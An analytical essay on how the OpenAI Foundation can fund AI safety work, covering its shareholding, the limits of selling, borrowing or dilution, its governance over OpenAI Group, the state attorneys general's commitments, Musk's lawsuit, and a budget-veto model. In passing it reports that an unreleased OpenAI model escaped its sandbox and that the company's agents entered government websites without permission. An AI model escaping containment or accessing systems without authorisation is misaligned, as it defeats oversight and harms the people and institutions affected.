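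Dividends would also be an expensive way to fund the foundation, because all shareholders receive them in proportion to their shares. For the foundation to get $1 billion from a 26% stake, OpenAI Group would have to pay out about $3.85 billion.

It is hard even to establish how fast OpenAI is approaching profitability. In late September 2026, news outlets put its annualized revenue near $70 billion. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had told investors the figure was about $50 billion. According to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, the gap arose because investors wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which counts sales that cloud companies such as Amazon and Google make on its behalf. OpenAI leaves such sales out. Investors adjusted for this difference and estimated that OpenAI had reached $40 billion in August.

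Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that the figure of about $70 billion came from applying the 70% revenue growth OpenAI later reported to an outside estimate of its earlier revenue. By OpenAI's method, revenue after that growth was $50 billion, which implies a starting point of about $29 billion. The correction came from mixing the two methods, and OpenAI had not lost $20 billion in sales.

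OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so the figure isn't money collected over a year. It can rise quickly after a good month or fall after a bad one. Since the foundation gets no dividends, these reports affect it mainly through the price at which it could sell shares.

### Selling shares or borrowing against them

Other OpenAI shareholders have already turned shares into cash. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion in shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires who each cashed out* (2026). Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years and could each sell up to $30 million. Staff later sold about $7 billion in shares at the $852 billion valuation, according to insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών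 ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital has also been selling part of its stake, according to Stanciuc's *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come* (2026).

These reports do not include the foundation among the sellers. A similar sale could still raise a lot of money relative to the foundation's current grants, since $1 billion is only about half a percent of its stake at the $852 billion valuation. But the entire employee sale of October 2025 was worth only 5% of the foundation's stake at the time, and covering the $25 billion commitment would have taken nearly four sales of that size with the foundation as the only seller.

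The employees' holding period and cap were terms of their own sale, and OpenAI has not announced similar limits for the foundation. The conditions that the California Attorney General negotiated would not obviously prevent the foundation from selling either. The foundation must give written approval before OpenAI Group sells itself, changes its stated mission, or in most cases issues new shares that vote for directors. It must also give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, including a change of control. Neither requirement covers a sale of the foundation's ordinary shares. However, private companies often restrict such sales by contract, and OpenAI Group may do so too.

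OpenAI's executives have signalled a stock market listing for early 2027, according to Business Today, but Sam Altman said in September 2026 that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. If OpenAI delays the listing for that reason, the foundation will also wait longer for its easiest source of cash for safety grants.

After a listing, the foundation would probably face a temporary limit on selling, as Anthropic's shareholders did. If OpenAI listed in March 2027, a 180-day limit would last until September, and a 365-day limit until March 2028. US securities rules also restrict how quickly a controlling shareholder can sell on the open market.

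The foundation's stake is so large that selling all of it would take several years. At the end of 2025, it was worth 1.7 times the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in the largest public offering ever. Other investors might also take a large sale by OpenAI's controlling shareholder as a sign that something is wrong.

The foundation could get cash without selling shares by borrowing against them. Suppose it borrowed $10 billion at 7% interest, with $40 billion of shares as collateral. It would owe $700 million a year in interest and receive no dividends, so it would have to pay the interest from the loan itself or by selling shares. If the share price halved, the collateral would be worth $20 billion. A lender that required collateral worth three times the loan would then demand another $10 billion in shares or partial repayment, perhaps at a time when the foundation couldn't sell shares at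 a good price.

A loan could reasonably cover a few months before a planned sale, if OpenAI's shareholder terms allow it. It would be a poor way to pay for years of safety research, because the foundation would remain fully exposed to the company's share price and would also have a debt to repay. News coverage of the foundation's tax filing doesn't mention such a loan.

### Gifts from the company

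The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and gave away about $41 million that year, so if it paid the grants in full, at least $27 million must have come from elsewhere. It has since paid out several hundred million dollars more. 凤凰网 and EconoTimes report the grants without identifying the source of the money. It could have come from a donation by OpenAI Group, a private share sale or a loan.

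A donation from OpenAI Group is much better for the foundation than a dividend. If the company gave it $1 billion, the company would be worth about $1 billion less, and the foundation's 26% stake would lose around $260 million in value. The other shareholders would bear the remaining $740 million of the loss. They might accept this to help the company's reputation, but they would have good reason to resist large donations every year.

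The foundation's firmest claim on the company is for help in kind. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the staff, research access, AI models and other services that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two organisations disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, and the company cannot end the agreement without the foundation's written consent. The foundation is entitled to this help even if the company makes no profit and nobody buys the foundation's shares. The claim doesn't cover cash, and the memorandum doesn't make clear how far the foundation may pass the free services on to organisations it funds.

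### Computing power for safety researchers

The foundation plans to give some grantees computing resources as well as money. According to its job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Resources*, a new team under Lennart Heim in the AI resilience programme will secure and distribute "the work AI systems can perform". The team was looking for at least two programme officers. One specialist would handle relations with OpenAI Group and try to obtain access to its models and tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually measure and charge for use. The same person would look into buying or renting computing power from other suppliers.

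The team expects AI to help with the problems it creates, for instance by speeding up research on biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety. If AI systems come to do a large part of this research, access to them could limit its pace more than salaries do. If a shortage then doubled the price of computing power, a $10 million computing grant would buy half as much research. The foundation could protect its grantees by reserving capacity in advance, but it would overpay if prices fell instead.

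Nobody yet knows how many additional resources grantees could use. The new staff are to study where more resources stop being useful and whether providing them directly creates more value than giving cash. Cash has the advantage that a research group can spend it on staff, computing power or a competitor's model. Free tokens for OpenAI's models are worth little to a group that mainly needs another engineer.

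Researchers who test OpenAI's models with free tokens from the company may also hesitate to publish results it dislikes, for fear of losing access. The foundation can reduce this risk by using several suppliers, as described in the advertisement, or by guaranteeing access for the whole length of a grant.

Donated tokens would also make safety budgets harder to compare. A company can value them at the price its customers pay, although running the model may cost it much less. A gift of tokens worth $100 million at list price could therefore be generous to researchers but cost the company far less than a cash grant of the same amount.

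### What happens when new investors buy in

A company that sells new shares reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own, which investors call dilution. The March 2026 round provides an example. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion and put in $122 billion, so the company was worth $852 billion afterwards. If the foundation owned 26% just before the round and bought no new shares, its percentage fell to:

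26% × 730/852 = 22.3%

The OpenAI Foundation's shares were still worth about $190 billion. Its stake fell from 26% to 22.3%, but the company's value rose from $730 billion to $852 billion because it had $122 billion more in cash.

Dilution makes the foundation poorer if OpenAI sells the new shares for less than they are worth. Suppose the company was really worth $730 billion, but investors paid $122 billion at a valuation of $365 billion. They would then own about 25% of it, and the foundation's percentage would fall to 19.5%. With the new money, the company would be worth $852 billion, so the foundation's shares would be worth $166 billion, about $24 billion less than before.

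OpenAI will probably need much more money for computing, so the foundation's percentage stake is likely to keep falling. The foundation's approval rights don't cover sales of new shares that carry no vote for directors, although it appoints the board that would decide on such a sale. Its control of the company doesn't shrink with its stake, because that control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N.

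### What happens if the share price halves

A fall in the share price affects the foundation differently because it brings no new cash into the company. Large swings in the value of AI companies have already happened. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price soon after they began trading, then rose to 45% above it. If OpenAI's share price fell by half from its March 2026 level, the foundation's $190 billion would become $95 billion. The warrant would also lose value, since the price would have to rise twice as far to reach the threshold.

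If its shares lost half their value, the foundation could still afford its $25 billion commitment, but it would need 26% of its shares instead of 13%. A grant budget set as a fixed percentage of its assets would fall by half. Universities and small research groups cannot easily dismiss half their staff one year and rehire them the next.

The foundation could protect part of the money by selling some shares beforehand. The table compares keeping all of the shares with selling $25 billion worth at the March price and holding the cash. It leaves out interest and any effect of the sale on the share price.

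| Change in share price | Wealth if the foundation keeps every share | Wealth if it first sells $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $95 billion | $107 billion |
| Stays the same | $190 billion | $190 billion |
| Doubles | $380 billion | $355 billion |

If the share price doubled after the sale, the foundation would have $25 billion less than if it had kept the shares, but it would still have $355 billion. If the price halved, the foundation would be $12 billion better off for having sold, and it would already hold the whole commitment in cash. Giving up less than 7% of its wealth if the price doubles seems reasonable for a foundation that wants to be sure it can fund a particular programme.

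### Keeping the shares or selling early

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* summarises OpenAI's argument that the foundation can give away more as the company succeeds by keeping both its shares and its control. Recent growth supports the argument for keeping the shares. At later funding-round prices, shares worth $1 billion at the recapitalization could have been worth about $2 billion a little over a year later. If the foundation had sold them immediately, it would have had about half as much for later grants.

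The foundation can apparently sell ordinary shares without losing its power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Under the memorandum, it keeps that power as long as it holds the Class N stock, and only the foundation's own board can decide to give that stock up.

A better argument for holding OpenAI's shares is that they may be most valuable when safety work is most urgent. If AI advances much faster than expected, the company may become far more profitable, and the foundation would have more money just as the risks increased. But this argument relies on OpenAI remaining among the leaders. If a competitor builds the most capable systems, the risks could increase while OpenAI's shares lose value. The foundation could have money for safety work in more of these cases if it sold some of its shares and bought stakes in other AI companies or in suppliers of computing power.

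A serious accident, or a government ban on an unsafe product, could also push OpenAI's share price down just when safety researchers needed more money. OpenAI might well cut its own safety teams to save cash. Outside grants would be unusually valuable, but a foundation that had kept all its wealth in OpenAI shares would have less to give.

Selling shares also weakens the foundation's financial reason to approve a risky product. With half as many shares, it would lose half as much from delaying a release for safety. It would also lose less from an accident, so selling doesn't automatically make it a more careful overseer. But its directors could more easily insist on a delay if next year's grants didn't depend on the share price.

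Safety grants will probably do more good this decade than later, so the foundation also has reason to sell some shares soon. At the latest valuation, its shares are worth up to about $280 billion. If it found enough buyers, it could raise the full $25 billion by selling roughly 9% of them and keep any growth in the rest.

The case for selling that much is strong, and it would be stronger if the foundation first decided how much of the proceeds to reserve for safety work. Selling would protect the money from a fall in OpenAI's share price, but without that decision the directors could still spend all of it on other causes.

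## Who controls the foundation and who can enforce its purpose

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders to elect its directors, so the sitting directors choose new ones. They decide how much money goes to safety work and appoint the board of OpenAI Group. If they neglect either job, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take them to court, but hardly anyone else can.

### The Class N shares

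The foundation's Class N stock gives its board the power to remove OpenAI Group's directors and the sole power to appoint them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

That vote is hard to win while the foundation owns a large block of ordinary shares. If each share carries one vote and the foundation votes a 26% stake against a dismissal, holders of 90% of the remaining shares must vote for it. If the foundation's stake fell to 10%, the required share would fall to 74%. Selling shares to pay for grants therefore makes the foundation's appointees slightly easier to dismiss, although the foundation would still choose their replacements.

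Besides its say over a sale or a change of mission, the foundation must approve changes to the company's governance guidelines and to the rights attached to the Class N stock. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had no comparable safeguard. It became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, in 2023. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI quietly gave up that status in May 2024 and still claimed to have it in court afterwards.

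The foundation's approval rights do not cover the company's annual budget. If OpenAI Group cut its safety staff, the foundation could replace the directors responsible, but it could not order the company to rehire people. Replacing a board over a budget dispute would be drastic, and the staff revolt after Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 would make directors hesitate to do it.

### The Safety and Security Committee

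The foundation has a Safety and Security Committee for decisions about particular models. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). That September it became an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. It also gained the power to delay launches (Fortune, 2024).

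Under the 2025 agreements with the two states' attorneys general, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirm authority the committee already had.

In November 2025 the other members were:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
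- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The public knows only some of the committee's powers. The details are in a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal. In *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, Rob Wiblin pointed out that if the members can decide for themselves what counts as safety, they could put almost any condition on a release.

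It is less clear whether they can stop a training run. The agreements explicitly mention only releases, but they also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety practices in developing models, which could plausibly include training. This matters because a model can do harm before its release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

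The committee also has to know enough to use its powers well. Weiss distinguishes directors who have the wrong incentives from directors who miss a danger because they know less than the company's managers. Independence helps with incentives but can widen the knowledge gap. Whitmer's main worry in November 2025 was that the committee consisted of four part-time volunteers without permanent staff. They can call on OpenAI Group's employees, but then they rely on the people they are supposed to check for information. Christiano's appointment as a director adds expertise but does not replace a staff.

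### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as its own risk policy required. On 18 August Altman wrote that "we" had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that this pause was two weeks long.

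At the end of September OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

No public evidence shows that the Safety and Security Committee ordered any of these steps. Managers announced and explained them, which fits the company's normal procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions.

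The committee may have pressed for a delay in private, or managers may have acted because they expected it to object, since a power to block can influence people even when it isn't used. But outsiders can't tell a committee with this kind of influence from one that does nothing. Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require written records of the committee's decisions, made at the time. Such records would help at least the attorneys general tell the difference.

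The pauses show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes delay a product for safety reasons. They also had other motives, because the company had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and technology executives were about to meet President Trump under pressure to be more accountable. A harder test of the foundation's power will come when managers want to release a model and the committee thinks they shouldn't.

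### Why a veto over releases does not set a budget

Suppose the committee blocks a release until OpenAI Group does more testing, and each month of delay costs the company $300 million in sales. The company would spend $50 million to finish the tests a month sooner. A veto can therefore increase spending on safety work, but only on work that helps get a model released.

Research that might produce useful results in five years gets no such help, and neither do grants to outside laboratories, because no release depends on them. OpenAI Group could disband a long-term research team, keep paying for the tests the committee wants, and release every model on schedule.

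A veto also doesn't determine how the company uses the staff and computing power that a delay frees up. Heath reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused training in August 2026, but managers can reverse such a shift as easily as they made it. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks. According to ETV Bharat, a spokesperson denied this and named several fields whose research leaders now report to Jain. Neither account shows whether the company was spending more or less on this work than before.

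Another part of the agreements may better protect internal safety spending. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance the two. If the size of the safety team counts as a safety issue, the directors can't legally cut the team just to increase profits.

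They could avoid that conclusion in at least two ways. They could treat the budget as ordinary business planning, to which the rule doesn't apply, or argue that spending the money on computing power would serve the mission better. The California memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues" precisely enough to rule out the first argument, and the breadth of the mission makes the second hard to refute.

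### Mostly the same people on both boards

In November 2025 every director of the foundation except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group. These shared directors included board chair Bret Taylor, Altman, and Kolter's three colleagues on the Safety and Security Committee at the time. The foundation's directors could remove the company's directors, but they would largely have been removing themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that this power is "effectively meaningless" if the directors are loyal mainly to the company.

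Christiano joined only the foundation's board and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter satisfy Delaware's condition that the foundation have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year of the recapitalization. California's condition requires that, in addition to Kolter, at least one person who was already a director in October 2025 serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano was not yet a director then, so on a literal reading his appointment doesn't meet that condition.

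Some overlap between the boards is useful because a director who sits on both knows what the company is planning. Kolter can learn this without being a director of OpenAI Group. He can attend all meetings of its board and receives the same information as its members, including everything they get about safety.

A director can also have a financial interest in OpenAI without owning its shares. Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sells access to OpenAI's models through its Poe app, and Taylor co-founded Sierra, which builds customer service software on models from OpenAI and others. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI calls some directors independent despite such relationships. If OpenAI listed on the stock market, US rules would require it to publicly disclose its directors' shareholdings and significant dealings with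 the company.

The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly lenient. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, which excludes employees and anyone with an interest that could compromise their judgment. But the company's own board decides whether an interest is serious enough to matter. Only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees.

Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, provided by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training may help a director who is confused about which duty applies, but it won't do much for one whose two duties conflict. For example, the foundation might consider a grant to a laboratory that looks for dangerous flaws in OpenAI's models. The research could serve the foundation's purpose well but seriously harm the company. The memorandum with the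 California Attorney General doesn't require directors on both boards to abstain from voting on such a grant.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have left the nonprofit as an ordinary minority shareholder. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had begun her review two months earlier. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to analyse the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Taylor acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with Delaware and California.

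California and Delaware obtained about 20 commitments, set out in California's memorandum of understanding and Delaware's statement of no objection. The two lists largely overlap. The main commitments, which concern safety and the foundation's money, are as follows.

| Commitment | Effect on safety | Effect on money |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors | It can choose people who take safety seriously | None directly |
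| Directors consider only the mission on safety issues | Profit is no longer a valid reason to accept a risk | No required budget |
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | It can stop a dangerous product | Pays for safety work only indirectly |
| The company follows the OpenAI Charter | It should stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and help it | Could greatly reduce the value of the foundation's shares |
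| The company provides staff, models and services free of charge | The foundation can use them for oversight and research | Saves the foundation money but provides no cash |
| The foundation must approve a sale of the company | It can refuse a careless buyer | It can refuse a low price |
| The company reports yearly on its progress towards the mission | The public may learn more about safety work | No required figures for safety spending |

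None of the published commitments sets a minimum for safety spending in the company's budget or the foundation's grants. They also don't set a payout rate or make the foundation's $25 billion pledge binding. OpenAI could probably keep all of these commitments in a year when the foundation gave nothing to AI safety, because the foundation's purpose is broad enough to cover other causes.

The California memorandum also specifies no fines or other penalties. If OpenAI breaks a promise, the attorney general can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither party can end the agreement alone. California's decision not to object depended on the accuracy of the information OpenAI had provided, and the attorney general reserved all his rights. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes both states' decisions not to object as conditional in this way.

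The attorneys general can ask questions before going to court. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior managers of the company must be available every quarter. If OpenAI proposes a change of control, he can hire experts to review it at the foundation's expense.

A judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep a specific promise, for example by restoring a power it had taken from the Safety and Security Committee. An attorney general who thought safety grants were too small would have a harder case, because there is no promised amount to enforce. The attorney general would have to show that the foundation's directors had breached their general duty to the mission, and courts give directors wide discretion over choices such as the size of grants.

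Not For Private Gain called the deal a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission. The group also worries that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better, and that this could affect release decisions. The effect is probably small in any single year, but it works against the committee's purpose.

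Whitmer co-wrote that statement, so his view is not independent of the group's. He found it harder to call the deal great compared with the previous structure, and he called it "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". The nonprofit used to have full control over the company's management. Now it can intervene on safety and choose the directors, but the company can sell AGI like any other product.

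OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its purpose. In May 2025, its lawyers told California's attorney general that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). OpenAI argues that its mission hasn't changed and that the nonprofit still controls the business. Both points are correct, but neither determines how much money safety work will get.

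### The 5% payout rule

US tax law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of the value of their investments each year and imposes a 30% tax on any shortfall. Public charities have no such minimum.

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity for tax purposes. It filed its 2024 return on Form 990, whereas private foundations must use Form 990-PF. A charity is legally a private foundation unless it qualifies for an exception. Schools and hospitals qualify because of what they do. Most other public charities have to show broad support, normally by getting at least a third of it over five years from the government or the general public. A charity that gets only a tenth from those sources can still qualify if it has other signs of public backing.

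A charity can pass such a test and still be extremely rich, because neither a rise in the value of its shares nor the gain from selling them counts as support. Large gifts are more of a problem, because under the most common version of the test, a private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of total support. A $1 billion cash gift from OpenAI Group could therefore endanger the foundation's status. Aprill concluded that the foundation still qualifies, but this is a scholar's analysis, not a ruling by the tax authorities.

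If the 5% rule applied, the foundation would have to pay out about $7 billion a year on shares worth $140.2 billion. That is seven times what it approved in grants over eight months of 2026, and slightly more than OpenAI's employees raised in their share sale of October 2025. At this rate the foundation would fulfil its $25 billion pledge in less than four years, and it would have to start selling shares soon.

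But the rule wouldn't reserve any money for safety, and the foundation could meet it entirely with grants for medical research. A private foundation and its insiders can also usually own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them, which tax regulations measure mainly by the power to elect directors. The OpenAI Foundation elects all of OpenAI Group's directors, so it would almost certainly have to give up control.

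Making the foundation follow the rules for private foundations could thus increase its grants but end its authority over releases. A payout promise could increase grants without ending that authority. For example, the foundation could have agreed with the attorneys general to spend 2% of its assets each year, with a quarter of that going to AI safety. With assets of $140.2 billion, it would then spend about $700 million a year on safety work and keep its Class N shares. Such a promise would be easy to check, and a court could enforce it.

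### Who can sue

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. A researcher or citizen who thinks the foundation neglects safety can write to the attorneys general but usually can't sue.

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so shareholders who together own at least 2% of it can also sue its directors on its behalf for neglecting its public purpose. Whitmer thinks such a case now has a better chance because the company's charter gives the mission priority on safety. However, at the valuation of $852 billion, 2% of the shares would cost about $17 billion. Delaware law lowers the threshold for listed companies to $2 million worth of shares, if that is less than 2%, so a stock market listing would allow far more people to bring a case.

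Even then, the case would concern the conduct of the company's directors, not the foundation's grants. Most shareholders also have little reason to sue for a slower release or a larger safety budget. The most likely plaintiffs are people who buy shares in order to bring such a suit.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, a former donor who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its purpose. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them through its investments.

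*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Musk asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. Other news reports put the sum at $150 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk's donations had come with no commitment that it would remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it.

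After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he knew about the conduct in question as early as 2021.

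Because the case was decided on timing, the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, told the court that they saw no problem with the for-profit company formed in partnership with Microsoft and that it had created value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

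Musk announced that he would appeal to the federal court of appeals for the Ninth Circuit. In July 2026 International Business Times Australia still described this as a promise. The appeal that had reached the Ninth Circuit by then was xAI's, in a separate trade-secrets case. If Musk won everything he asked for, the nonprofit would have more money and OpenAI would have new leaders, but the nonprofit's directors would still decide how much to spend on safety.

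## Separating the power to propose grants from the power to block them

Courts are unlikely to tell the OpenAI Foundation's directors how much to spend on safety, so firmer protection for that spending would have to come from how the foundation makes decisions. A funder can split a decision between a proposal body, which chooses the grants or budgets to put forward, and a veto body, which can block proposals but can't make its own.

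One reason to separate these powers is that few people can judge safety research well. A director who has run a software company may not be able to tell a promising plan for detecting deception in AI models from a hopeless one. Specialists can, but their field is small, so they often know the applicants, and they may overrate the importance of their own subject. A veto held by outsiders helps guard against capture, in which a body that should serve the public starts to serve the people it funds or oversees.

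Capture can also come from the company. Directors with ties to an AI developer might cut safety grants that embarrass it, and a safety body could be given the power to veto those cuts. A funder therefore has to choose which group proposes grants and which can block them, and that choice can change the safety budget severalfold.

### The agenda-setter model

The standard model of this choice comes from research on local government. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses towns where a school board or public agency proposes a budget and residents vote to accept or reject it but can't amend it. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget. At the time, 22 US states used referendums to decide local school taxes and budgets.

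Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the "agenda setter" and assume that it wants the largest budget it can get. Their example is a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the town. A resident who wants a moderate budget will still vote for a large one if the fallback is worse, so a worse fallback lets the agenda setter ask for more.

They illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Residents with a crumbling old bridge will approve a more expensive new one than residents whose old bridge still works. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, if the old bridge is worth replacing, its condition doesn't affect the best size for the new one.

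When Romer and Rosenthal published their model, they were still preparing to test it on Oregon school districts, which needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit. The state calculated each district's limit from its 1916 spending plus 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with low limits would spend more than otherwise similar districts with high ones, because their voters faced a worse fallback if they rejected the proposed budget.

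### Safety experts propose and others can block

The same reasoning applies to a foundation deciding what share of its yearly grants goes to AI safety. Suppose that safety experts propose the share and want 60%. The veto body wants 20%, and if it blocks the proposal, safety gets 5%. Each body prefers shares closer to its ideal.

The fallback of 5% is 15 percentage points below the veto body's ideal. The veto body will therefore accept any share up to 15 points above its ideal, since that is no worse than the fallback:

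highest acceptable share = 20% + (20% − 5%) = 35%

The experts propose 35% and get it. If they proposed 40%, the veto body would block the proposal and safety would receive 5%. This assumes that a body accepts a proposal when it is indifferent, as the veto body is at exactly 35%. In practice, the experts might propose 34% to avoid a veto.

The veto kept the experts from getting the 60% they wanted, but the result is still well above the veto body's ideal. The experts got the whole benefit of reaching an agreement because only they could propose a figure.

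Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter wants as much money as possible, whereas these experts would stop at 60%. Romer and Rosenthal also consider a proposer with such a limit and find that it hardly changes the analysis. The proposer gets the amount it prefers if the others will accept it, and otherwise gets the most they will accept.

### A commercially minded board proposes and safety experts can block

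Suppose a board with commercial interests proposes the budget and wants to give safety work 5%. A safety body that wants 60% can only veto the proposal. If it does, safety work gets the fallback share of 10%.

The safety body will block anything below 10%. It would gladly accept 20% or 40%, but the board prefers 10% to any higher share and never offers one, so the share stays at 10%. The veto has prevented a cut to 5%, but it can't raise spending, even though the safety body cares a great deal about the outcome and may know more about the subject than the board.

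If the fallback were zero, the veto would have even less effect. The board would propose its preferred 5%, and the safety body would accept it because the alternative would be nothing.

The table shows the share that safety receives under different fallbacks, with the same preferences as before.

| Fallback | Experts (60%) propose, others (20%) can block | Board (5%) proposes, safety body (60%) can block |
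|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 5% |
| 5% | 35% | 5% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |

When the fallback is zero, safety gets eight times as much if the experts propose as it does if the other body proposes. Once the fallback reaches 20%, it no longer matters who proposes, because one body blocks every increase and the other blocks every cut. A safety advocate who can win only one concession from a foundation should therefore probably ask for a high fallback rather than a veto.

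A low fallback helps the experts only if the veto body dislikes it. In the first row of the table, the experts get 40% because the veto body wants 20% and would be unhappy with 0%. If it wanted only 2%, the experts could get no more than 4%.

Romer and Rosenthal give a similar warning about "zero-base" budgeting, in which government programmes must regularly justify their whole budget. The method is meant to control spending, but it can strengthen an agency whose work legislators consider essential, because they will approve a larger budget than they want if the alternative is to close the agency.

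### Secrets, repeated votes and deals

Romer and Rosenthal's model describes a single vote in which the proposer knows what everyone wants. It leaves out trades between issues and assumes that the proposer can't change the fallback. The foundation examples also treat each body as one person, but Romer and Rosenthal show that with many voters, the voter whose support decides the result can change with the fallback.

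Uncertainty weakens the proposer's position. Suppose the experts don't know whether the veto body wants 20% or 10%. With a fallback of 5%, a body that wants 20% will accept up to 35%, and one that wants 10% will accept up to 15%. The experts can propose 15% and be sure of getting it, or propose 35% and risk falling back to 5%. If the two possibilities are equally likely, proposing 35% is the better gamble because it yields 20% on average. But half the time safety work gets only 5%, although both sides would have preferred 10%.

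The veto body can take advantage of this if the two sides meet every year. A body that wants 20% loses nothing by rejecting 35%, since the 5% it gets instead is equally far from its ideal. If the rejection convinces the experts that it really wants 10%, they will offer 15% the following year, which is much closer to 20%. Experts who expect this may ask for less than 35% from the start, so the simple model probably overstates what a proposer can get in a long relationship. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) covers uncertain turnout and a series of elections.

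A safety body with only a veto can use the same tactic. If it rejects the board's offer of 5% for a year or two and accepts a fallback of zero, the board may offer more to end the dispute. This works only if the board would rather fund some safety work than none, and it requires the safety body to let researchers go unpaid in the meantime.

If last year's share becomes this year's fallback, then once the experts have won 35%, the veto body can't bring it back down, because it can't propose a lower share. A veto body that looks ahead will therefore be more reluctant to agree to 35% in the first place.

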